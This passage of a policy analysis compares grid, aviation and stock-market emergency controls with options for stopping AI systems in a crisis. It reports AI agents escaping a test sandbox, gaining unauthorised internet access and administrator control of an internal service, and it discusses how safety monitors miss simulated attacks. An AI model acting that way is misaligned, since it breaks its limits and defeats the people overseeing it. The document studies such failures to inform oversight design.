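It is hard to measure how much the mandatory standards have helped, because blackouts on the scale of 2003 were rare before them too. According to the training site EZ-pdh, nobody can guarantee against blackouts. But operators do use their authority to shed load. In February 2021, power stations failed across Texas during a winter storm, and the state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off electricity to millions of people. This prevented a total collapse of the grid but endangered the people who were disconnected. Many homes had no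 heating for days, and more than 200 people died in the storm.

### Clearing the sky

Until September 11, 2001, nobody had ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. That morning, 22 regional centres of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directed high-altitude traffic, and the FAA's Command Center in Virginia oversaw the flow of traffic nationwide. FAA headquarters in Washington was ultimately responsible for the airspace.

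The FAA had a procedure for hijackings. As staff explained at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), controllers would tell their supervisors, who would notify headquarters. An official there would ask the Pentagon for a fighter aircraft to follow the hijacked flight at a discreet distance. The procedure was designed for hijackings in which the aircraft was easy to find, there was time to go through the chain of command, and the hijackers did not want to crash, but none of this was true on 9/11.

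Each regional centre knew only part of what was happening. At about 8:55, a manager at the New York centre tried to report a second hijacking, but regional managers were busy discussing the first one and refused to be disturbed. The second aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 9:03.

The regional centres then acted on their own. The Boston centre stopped departures from every airport in its area. At about 9:05 the New York centre closed its airspace, so that no aircraft could take off, land or fly through it. Boston also asked the Command Center to send a cockpit security warning to aircraft nationwide, but the commission's staff found no evidence that Command Center managers told any centre to issue one.

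Ben Sliney, the Command Center's national operations manager, gave the nationwide order on his first day in that job. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from a television report that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Shortly afterwards, Sliney ordered every FAA facility to tell aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to an account in the Rutgers Law Review. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and they landed safely. The hijackers of United flight 93 ignored the order, and that aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

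Sliney used his broad everyday authority over national air traffic to clear the airspace, which nobody had planned for and the hijacking procedure did not tell him to do. Others also improvised that morning. At 8:34 the Boston centre bypassed the chain of command to contact the military, and a general told a subordinate to launch fighters and "get permission later". Unlike a pilot in command, these officials had no explicit right to act first and report afterwards, so they had to trust that their superiors would approve.

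The order came about 40 minutes after the second crash. That was slower than New York's closure of its own airspace, but quick for an unprecedented decision that affected a whole country.

Sliney still didn't know how many aircraft had hijackers on board, but he didn't need to, because landing was a safe instruction for every other flight. FirstEnergy's operators also lacked information, but they had no such simple remedy, because they needed to know roughly where to cut power and how much. A fallback operator can act before fully understanding an emergency if a harmless action is available.

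Sliney depended on thousands of pilots, each in command of one flight, to land the aircraft, and on controllers to keep them apart. Having a system-level operator did not remove the need for local ones. If the pilots had forgotten how to land without a computer, the same order would have been a disaster.

### A rule in place of a decision

American stock exchanges rely on a rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, instead of a person to halt trading in a crash. The rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7% below its previous close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market normally closes, only the 20% threshold applies, according to JD Supra. If the index closes at 5,000, everyone knows that the next day's thresholds will be 4,650,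 4,350 and 4,000.

The exchanges first adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the early rules stopped trading for an hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. That was about 12% of the Dow's value in 1988, but it would have been less than 4% at the level the Dow reached in early 1997. Fixed thresholds therefore need regular revision, including those in AI laws, such as the cost of the computing power used to develop a model.

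By 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the "flash crash" of May 6 did not trigger. That afternoon, one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued them at over $4 billion and described how traders spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Many trading firms had their own safety limits, which made their systems hold back from the market when prices moved too far. With few buyers left, some shares sold for less than a cent and others for as much as $100,000, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

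Each of those safety limits protected the firm that set it, but together they removed the buyers the market needed. Similarly, the 20 hospitals' separate fallback plans would together exhaust the staffing agencies.

The Dow fell by 998.5 points, as Pengelly reports in *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*. That drop of about 9% was just short of the market-wide circuit breaker's threshold, so the breaker did not trip. The index recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

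A different automatic mechanism did operate at 2:45 and 28 seconds, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers appeared and prices then stabilised, according to the regulators' report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Trading in many individual shares remained chaotic for some minutes more. The timing is good evidence, though not proof, that the pause caused the recovery. No official could have noticed the fall, understood it and halted trading within those few seconds.

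The SEC at first favoured separate breakers for individual shares, according to WatersTechnology's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers in Case of Emergency*. In 2012 the exchanges adopted uniform market-wide rules with lower thresholds. These rules first halted trading at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the 7% breaker tripped on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. *2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020) reports that market-wide breakers had tripped only once before, in 1997.

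The World Federation of Exchanges found that the March 2020 halts were effective, but it represents the exchanges that run the breakers, so it is not neutral. Nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without a halt. A standard objection to breakers is that traders may rush to sell as a threshold approaches, before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%, and suspended it after four trading days because it appeared to be adding to the panic. An automatic stop can therefore make matters worse if its designers choose the wrong threshold.

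A rule also responds only to what it measures. On the morning of September 11, share prices had not yet fallen, so no circuit breaker would have tripped. The New York exchanges stayed closed because people decided not to open them. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) describes discretionary powers to stop trading that exist alongside automatic halts.

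### The roles against the five conditions

The scores below are judgements. Those for today's grid are based on what the standards require, which may differ from what a control room would manage in an actual emergency.

| Condition | Grid in Ohio, 2003 | Grid under mandatory standards | FAA operations manager, 2001 | Market-wide circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Partly met: the utility and the coordinator both had roles, with gaps between them | Met: written division of duties | Partly met: one manager for national traffic, but nobody named for this emergency | Met: every exchange applies the same rule |
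| Authority | Mostly met: FirstEnergy could cut customers off, but MISO had limited power over it | Met | Met in practice, by stretching an everyday power | Met: trading stops without anyone's consent |
| Awareness | Not met | Required, but dependent on working tools | Partly met: the facts were scattered and some came from television | Met for the index, and for nothing else |
| Duty | Weak: no penalties | Met: the coordinator "shall act" | Unclear: general responsibility for traffic | Met: the rules bind the exchanges |
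| Means | Partly met: few remote switches, no simulator training | Required: load-shedding plans that are fast enough | Met: controllers, pilots and airports | Met: trading can stop at once |

None of the human operators met every condition during the emergency. Sliney succeeded with patchy information and no written plan because he had ample means to act. FirstEnergy's operators failed despite having a clearer mandate. In this small sample, a strong legal mandate seems to matter less than whether the operator can see the danger and has a safe way to respond.

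### What makes a system-level role workable

A fallback operator for a whole system needs something to measure. The stock market's circuit breaker uses one number, and engineers often treat the grid as having one too, its frequency, which drops across the network when demand exceeds supply. On the day of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's frequency charts kept working all afternoon but provided little useful information, because the trouble lay in overloaded lines and low voltage. A single system-wide number is therefore convenient but not essential, as long as instruments can measure whatever matters.

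An AI outage is easy to measure, but plausible wrong answers are much harder to measure because someone has to compare them with the truth. A wrong clinic appointment and a missed fraudulent payment are also different kinds of error, and no index combines them.

The network also needs known boundaries. Grid companies know which lines and power stations they are connected to. On September 11, 2001, the FAA knew where most aircraft were, although the hijackers made three of them harder to follow by turning off their transponders. Nobody has a similar record of where AI is running, because models can run unnoticed inside other software or as downloaded copies.

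Boundaries can also stop a failure from spreading. Québec almost entirely escaped the 2003 blackout because its main links to the neighbouring grids use direct current, which acts as a buffer. But such links can't supply instant help when a generator fails. Hospitals could get similar protection by using different AI models from developers that don't share suppliers, though staff who know one hospital's system would then be less able to help at another.

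Emergency control also depends on how many people have to cooperate. In 2004, the grid had 18 coordinators overseeing about 140 local control areas, and Sliney could reach the whole country through a limited number of FAA facilities. The most powerful AI models similarly come from a few companies, and an official could reach them all by telephone in an hour. But thousands of deployers would have to keep their own services running, and no official has a list of their phone numbers.

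The biggest difference with AI is that no emergency action is known to be safe. Whatever the cause of an emergency, grid operators can shed load, aircraft can land and exchanges can stop trading, though a trading halt is safe mainly because it is short. Switching off AI everywhere would be unsafe for some services, so an official who ordered it could not be as confident as Sliney was about landing aircraft.

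Drills are the easiest of the missing features to supply. NERC's policies in 2003 recommended practising simulated emergencies, but FirstEnergy relied on experience from normal operations. Nobody had rehearsed clearing the airspace either, but pilots and controllers land aircraft every day, so the emergency order involved familiar work at an unusual volume. Staff who have handed a task to AI would need more drills than pilots do to be equally ready, because they no longer do the work every day.

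### Whether the grid once looked as hard to govern

A sceptic might answer that the grid only looks manageable in hindsight. In 2003 it crossed an international border, and its owners were private companies, public agencies and cooperatives, some of them competitors. In the Midwest, MISO and a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, had to manage 18 boundaries between control areas along their common border. The standards were vague and nobody could enforce them. The grid's fallback arrangements in July 2003 had many of the same gaps as those for AI in late 2026.

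NERC found a way to assign duties without first simplifying the industry. It listed 16 functions needed to keep the grid reliable and set out to identify an organisation responsible for each one in every part of North America. The task force explained that the kind of company performing a function matters less than having some responsible party perform it. A similar list for AI could include detecting faults, stopping a model, running each service without the model and counting a region's reserve staff. Different organisations could hold different functions, and the list would show which functions had nobody in charge.

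The sceptic is right that rules can create several of the conditions. They can name an operator, make companies share data and require drills. Rules also helped create the grid's safe action, since engineers had to install the switches and decide whom to disconnect. A law could similarly require a hospital to design a reduced service that its remaining staff could run by hand.

But emergency rules are considerably easier to write for the grid than for AI. Every part of the grid carries the same product, so cutting a megawatt of demand in Akron could relieve a line on the way to Cleveland. AI services are less interchangeable. Rules for AI would have to define a safe state separately for each kind of service, and a spare ambulance dispatcher could not step in to check card payments. Power lines also change slowly enough for an engineer's map to stay useful for years, while someone would have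 to revise the AI rules as the models and their uses changed.

After the blackout of 1965, it took 40 years and a second great blackout for the grid to get mandatory standards. Firms could hand much of their work to AI, and lose the people who know how to do it, in far less time. Some of the grid's rules would be worth copying without waiting for a full inventory of AI. An N-1 test for hospitals, for example, requires only the name of the model most of them use and the number of people who could do its work tomorrow, not a measure of how the model behaves.

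## Which institutions could take the role for AI

NERC could divide the grid's emergency duties among organisations that already ran parts of it. AI also has organisations that could take on such duties, from the companies that build the models to a task force that President Trump set up in October 2026. They differ widely in how far they meet the five conditions of the fallback role: naming, authority, awareness, duty and means.

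### Developers and automatic shutdown

A developer can usually stop a model on its own computers sooner than anyone else, and it can watch what its agents are doing. Outsiders know which company built the model but rarely know who there can switch it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish who can stop a system, who answers for letting it run, when the arrangement began, and a figure that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. Developers would also have to show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. In July 2026 OpenAI needed ten days to be sure it had shut down one family of models. A test beforehand would probably have revealed the problem.

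Developers have a weaker duty to take over and fewer means to do so. Several laws require them to report serious incidents, but none requires them to take over. A developer can withdraw the booking model that 20 hospitals share, but it has no schedulers to send to those hospitals.

OpenAI also wants software to make the most urgent decisions. Its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Software could stop suspicious activity in seconds, but staff would no longer have half an hour to rule out a false alarm.

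How much an automatic stop can safely control depends on the accuracy of the monitor that triggers it. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and one of them is dangerous. The monitor catches a dangerous agent 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 0.1% of the time. On an average day it stops about 100 harmless agents and 0.9 dangerous ones, so more than 99% of its stops are mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake ends one test run. If each mistake switched off the model for every customer, hospitals that use it to run their booking desks would lose that service about 100 times a day.

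Monitors also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. These figures come from a risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the monitoring may have improved since. A shutdown must also reach every computer the system runs on, and powerful AI runs on many at once.

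Automatic shutdown is most useful for halting a single agent or test while a person works out what happened. Software cannot be held legally responsible for a bad decision or do the work of the system it has stopped.

### Deployers and cloud companies

A hospital can stop using a model without anyone's permission, and it already has to look after its patients when software fails. It is closer to the work than any other candidate and, if it has kept enough trained schedulers, better equipped to take over.

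Still, a deployer may not know everything it is running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found AI agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The survey was commissioned by a company that sells tools to control agents, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough. They propose that every organisation keep a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires and an expiry date. If the owner left and nobody renewed the agent, it would stop. This would clear out forgotten agents, but a hospital would need a warning before an agent that handled urgent referrals expired over a weekend.

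Software companies have begun to sell tools that let deployers stop their AI agents. Salesforce's tool can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents use to reach other systems. Salesforce claims that the block works even if an agent tries to evade it.

Cloud companies and data-centre operators can cut off the computers an AI runs on. But they mostly see how much computing a customer uses, so they may not be able to tell a hospital's booking model from an agent attacking a hospital. They have no general duty to intervene when a customer's AI fails. Without a law of the kind the British amendment NC12 would allow, a cloud company that cut off a customer on suspicion might also be sued for breach of contract.

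The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 to build control into the chips that run AI. A chip would need a valid licence to run, so whoever issued the licences could stop even a copied model by refusing to renew them. But countries would have to agree to put the licence check in all cutting-edge chips, and engineers would have to harden it against attack. Chips already in use would presumably keep running without a licence. The issuer would also have enormous power, because refusing to renew a licence could shut down everything else on the chip.

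### Regulators, emergency agencies and safety institutes

Sector regulators know the services that depend on AI and can give orders to the organisations that provide them. With the right law, a health regulator could make the 20 hospitals keep trained schedulers or limit how many of them shared a model. It would have no power over the model's developer or banks that used the same model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let each sector define which decisions are important and when AI must be stopped, but only above a common minimum, because every sector will claim to be an exception.

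An emergency-management agency, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in the United States, is good at other parts of the job. Its staff know how to run a control room through the night, move people and supplies, and get hospitals and police to work from the same plan. Those skills would help after any large AI failure. But the agency's reserves suit floods and hurricanes, and it would depend on others to tell it that a model had gone wrong. FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. If H.R. 9917 passed, that department's Secretary would have the power to stop models, so one department would have both that power and some of the means to respond to a failure.

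Several countries have AI safety or security institutes, which employ technical experts and test models by agreement with developers. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that these institutes should become public authorities on AI with a formal role in crises. It also proposes that allied countries' institutes set up joint rapid-response teams, as the World Health Organization does for disease outbreaks. The teams would diagnose a threat and help contain it.

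The institutes seem better suited to advising than to giving the order. Much of their access depends on developers' cooperation, and a developer might show less to an institute that could shut it down. They also know a great deal about how models behave in tests but much less about the staff available to take over, such as how many ambulance dispatchers a city has kept.

### The Super Intelligence Force

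Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term he has told federal agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and the government has not presented it as a conventional regulator.

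Trump's Super Intelligence Force appears to have no power of its own to stop a model. When it launched, Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes its members as "a group of advisers". The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules.

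The four leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving consumers. But the four do not include the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the export letter in June, or the Secretary of Homeland Security.

The task force has nevertheless begun giving instructions. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said the task force immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that wants good relations with the White House will probably comply with such a request. It would be less likely to comply if the task force asked it to switch off its best-selling model within the hour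 and the company's engineers thought the danger was exaggerated.

The task force could do more for awareness. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents, and Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reports. At a meeting on November 12, members discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA notes that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. Unless Congress renewed it, companies would have a new reason to withhold this information just as the government was asking them to report more.

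In November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to coordinate its own investigations and lawsuits involving AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will also be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors can punish a company for breaking the law, but a case would usually come long after the emergency.

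### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

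The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

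The accord therefore mainly improves awareness inside the companies. If the controls work, a developer should notice sooner that its agents have left a test. Outsiders can also check whether the companies meet their dated commitments, but none of these commitments gives an outsider power to stop a model or requires anyone to keep a service running. Each company hires its own auditor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can stop paying a checker who disagrees with it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six signatories.

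### International channels

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Chatham House compares such emergency lines to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, American officials could use the line to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. That might prevent retaliation, but it would not let China stop the agents.

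UN bodies have even less operational power. The UN's scientific panel on AI gathers evidence and sets out options for governments. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Chatham House expects forums that need unanimity to be too slow for an emergency. These forums can still agree on common definitions beforehand, so that governments mean the same thing when they report a loss of control.

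### The candidates against the five conditions

The ratings below are judgements about the position in late 2026.

| Candidate | Naming | Authority | Awareness | Duty | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Partly met: the company is clear, the person often is not | Strong over models they run, none over downloaded copies | Best view of their own agents, poor view of dependent services | Weak: must report some incidents | Can stop a model but cannot do its work |
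| Deployers | Partly met | Full over their own use | See wrong results, but may not know all their agents | Existing duties to their users | Good only if they kept trained staff |
| Cloud and data-centre operators | Not met | Can cut off computing, within their contracts | Weak | None specific to AI failures | Fast, but may stop unrelated services |
| Sector regulators | Partly met, one sector at a time | Over organisations in the sector, rarely over developers | Patchy | General duties to oversee the sector | Can require reserves, but have few of their own |
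| Emergency-management agencies | Not met for AI | None over models | Dependent on others' reports | General duties in disasters | Strong in logistics, weak in AI |
| AI safety institutes | Not met | Mostly advisory | Good in tests, limited afterwards | None to take over | Experts, but no replacement services |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly met: four known leaders, no defined emergency role | Apparently none of its own | A reporting system is planned | To advise the president | Few of its own |
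| International channels | Not met | None | Can pass on warnings | None to take over | None |
| Automatic shutdown | Met if everyone knows the rule | Whatever its owner has connected to it | Only what the monitor detects | Stays with its owner | Stops fast, replaces nothing |

Developers are best able to stop a model and deployers are best able to replace its work, so an emergency response would need both. Bodies such as an emergency agency or a White House task force could bring them together, but currently have little authority over either.

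### Agreeing on a trigger beforehand

An organisation can take over only once somebody has decided that there is an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for that decision. They also found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, which means passing a problem to people with more authority. Governments and developers disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs mattered most.

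Somani and colleagues recommend that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write escalation rules, rehearse them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports, protect employees who raise the alarm and keep track of large computing resources. Tracking matters because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

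California and OpenAI have since dealt with part of this list. California now requires incident reports, and OpenAI has written an escalation rule for its own staff. But nothing connects OpenAI's rule, which governs when to pause a test, to H.R. 9917, which would govern when a Secretary may give an order. An on-call engineer could follow the company's rule perfectly without any official learning that the situation had become a public emergency.

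China has a legal framework that could make this connection. Its Emergency Response Law divides the management of any disaster into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI, with ten incident categories and four severity levels.

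*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill in the first two phases. Chinese regulators would require each leading developer to commit in advance to a safety policy that sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which results count as crossing a threshold and what protection follows. For instance, a developer might promise to restrict access to a model if tests showed that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, have published a similar voluntary framework, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

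Red lines let regulators and developers argue about a threshold before anyone is under pressure. However, Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to building codes that prevent fires rather than fire escapes that limit the losses, and a fallback operator is closer to a fire escape. Their thresholds also measure what a model can do, while the damage from switching it off depends on how many services use it. A booking model with no dangerous capabilities would never cross a red line, even if every hospital in the country relied on it. An emergency plan for AI would therefore need a second threshold, based on how many services depend on a model.

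Chatham House applies the same idea to governments, proposing emergency powers that start automatically when predefined conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict AI systems and activate contacts abroad. Courts would set limits on these powers, and the government would have to be open about using them.

It also recommends that countries draft international agreements before a crisis, because negotiators who start from nothing will be too slow. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft had existed for years, so governments could move fairly quickly once they were ready to agree. For AI, countries would settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance. They would write the text in separable parts to fit different kinds of crisis, and rely on existing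 bodies for enforcement where possible.

A draft agreement helps most with decisions that take weeks, such as which country investigates or who may inspect a data centre. The gases did their damage over decades, so diplomats had time to use their draft. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 76 hours to keep its agents out of Hugging Face, so officials could have used only powers already in force.

### A supervisor inside the laboratory

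Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator can only look and warn, and that each laboratory needs a supervisor who can also stop certain actions. They use bank supervision as their model because bank supervisors have their own legal powers and banks cannot cut off their pay.

In their design, all participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would administer it. A supervisor with a concern would first take it to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

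- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test them.

That third power needs more careful wording. OpenAI's agents broke out on their own in July, without the company deciding to let them out. The contract should therefore let the supervisor act on an escape as well as on a decision to allow one.

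The supervisor would also measure the build and check times that the paper wants developers to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory starts work on a new model before anyone has dealt with important problems in the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. Each laboratory would publish a rule in advance on what it must finish before the next major step. OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May. If the company's rule had required a full explanation of any such access, OpenAI could not have moved on until somebody had worked out what it meant.

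Laboratories could publish the names, times and rules immediately and on their own. Giving someone else the power to stop them would require a contract, and lasting supervision would require a law. The paper acknowledges that contracts are weak, since a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. It also notes that three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if the idea is adopted.

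Even with legal authority, this supervisor would not be a complete fallback operator. Working inside the laboratory, it could stop a dangerous model but would know little about the services that depend on it. It might also fail to use its power. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed. They therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act.

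### Filling the role when the emergency begins

The incident command system is a compromise between having one permanent national operator and having none. Californian fire services developed it after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies used different radio terms and answered to separate chiefs. American emergency services now use it for many kinds of disaster.

Nobody is in command until there is an incident. The first qualified responder to arrive becomes the incident commander and keeps the role until someone else formally takes it. The incoming commander gets a briefing on what has happened, what the crews are doing and what they need, and everyone involved is told of the transfer. If the incident grows, the commander appoints people to run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each supervisor normally directs about five people. When several agencies have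 legal responsibility, they can form a unified command, which sets one list of objectives while each agency keeps its powers.

If an AI agent behaved suspiciously, the first commander could be the developer's on-call engineer, who would stop it. If the agent had reached another organisation's computers, command would pass to a government cybersecurity agency within a fixed time, perhaps two hours. If the stop had also interrupted hospital bookings, the health authority would join a unified command and decide which patients came first. The engineer, whose expertise is in the model and not in running hospitals, would go back to tracing the fault.

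This arrangement meets the naming condition without choosing one official for every possible failure. It also reduces the risk that an official with no real control is scapegoated, because the handover log records who was in charge and what they knew at the time.

Incident command would not have been enough in July 2026. It starts when somebody recognises an incident, but OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert. A government agency could not have taken command of an incident that nobody had declared, so incident command needs a reporting system and an agreed trigger.

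Firefighters also arrive with engines, hoses and practice. The commander of an AI incident could have an excellent plan but only 30 schedulers in a region that needs 100. Wildfire crews work together every summer, whereas a model's developer and a regional health authority may never have spoken.

### The case against a single holder

Some critics think nobody should have a general power to stop AI, partly because it could be abused. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might help an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The judge found the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The ruling was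 preliminary, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law. Even so, the ruling is good evidence that courts need to be able to check such powers. In a similar dispute, a government could use a general stop power to put far more pressure on a company.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a government kill switch for communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

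A single official who holds the shutdown switch can fail by doing nothing as well as by doing harm. They might be unreachable, or the developer might wrongly reassure them. Someone could also attack the switch. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of one of the company's internal services. An intruder with similar control over a national shutdown system could switch off hospitals and banks without attacking them directly.

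False alarms do more harm as the power to stop AI systems grows. A developer that wrongly stops one agent loses an afternoon's work, but a national official who wrongly stops a model used by hospitals, banks and ambulance services may cause deaths.

A national official also cannot recall copied model weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own proposal, because an open model has no single company for a supervisor to work in.

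Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use H.R. 9917 quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He expects companies to treat the bill's legal requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer. And because American law does not govern Chinese systems, he fears the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage.

His point about speed is largely right, since even OpenAI needed ten days for its own shutdown. But because an emergency may last for weeks, this is a stronger argument for early warning and automatic stops than for leaving the government without power. Any minimum standard does risk creating a false baseline. Reason draws a parallel with commercial drones, where China came to dominate the market while American companies faced years of approvals. The comparison is weak, because H.R. 9917 would not make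 a company seek approval before releasing a model. The strength of Thierer's concern about competition depends on how often the government used the power. Maintaining a shutdown system would be a modest cost for a company that never received an order, but losing its main product for a month could drive customers away permanently.

### Limits on the power

Lawmakers can reduce several of these dangers by limiting the power. Graduated orders, which H.R. 9917 already envisages, make a mistake less harmful. In the hospitals' case, an official might stop the model from making new bookings but leave existing appointments visible to staff.

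Court review protects against abuse, but it may take weeks, while an emergency order takes effect at once. An expiry date on the order would help in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contracts for their supervisors include a fast right of appeal and allow only a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. A law could limit ministers in the same way. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge renewed it, a minister could still act immediately in a real emergency, but one who wanted to punish a company would have to produce evidence within three days.

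Drills test whether the official can be reached at night, whether the developer can carry out the order and whether hospitals can manage without the model. Chatham House recommends exercises for decision-makers, and Somani and colleagues recommend them for developers. The most useful drill would include both groups and some organisations that depend on the model, because July's delays came largely from the gaps between teams and companies.

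None of these limits helps with copied weights. For those, governments would have to rely on the data centres that run the copies, and on the organisations under attack to defend themselves.

### Several centres, each with its own stop

The main alternative is several centres of control. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that AI has no single centre now, because the model, the computers and the services that use them belong to different organisations in different countries. They call an arrangement "polycentric" when partly independent centres watch one another and each has its own way to act. Laboratories can stop training, deployers can refuse to use a model, legislatures can attach conditions to the money they spend on AI, and investors can refuse to fund a company that will not say who controls its systems.

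The amount that each centre can stop makes a large difference. Suppose ten regulators could each switch off a model for the whole country, and each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one national shutdown by mistake would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

If each regulator could stop the model only in its own sector, mistaken orders would be just as common, but each would affect one sector instead of ten. A government that wanted to punish a developer would also need several regulators to cooperate, and some might refuse. And if the health regulator were slow to act in a real emergency, the financial regulator could still protect the banks.

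Having several centres works much less well when a failure crosses sectors. Suppose one model handles hospital bookings, checks card payments for fraud and assigns ambulances. The health regulator sees a few wrong appointments, the financial regulator sees a small rise in blocked payments, and the ambulance service sees some odd routes. Each might reasonably decide that its own evidence does not justify stopping the model, even though the reports together would clearly point to a fault in it.

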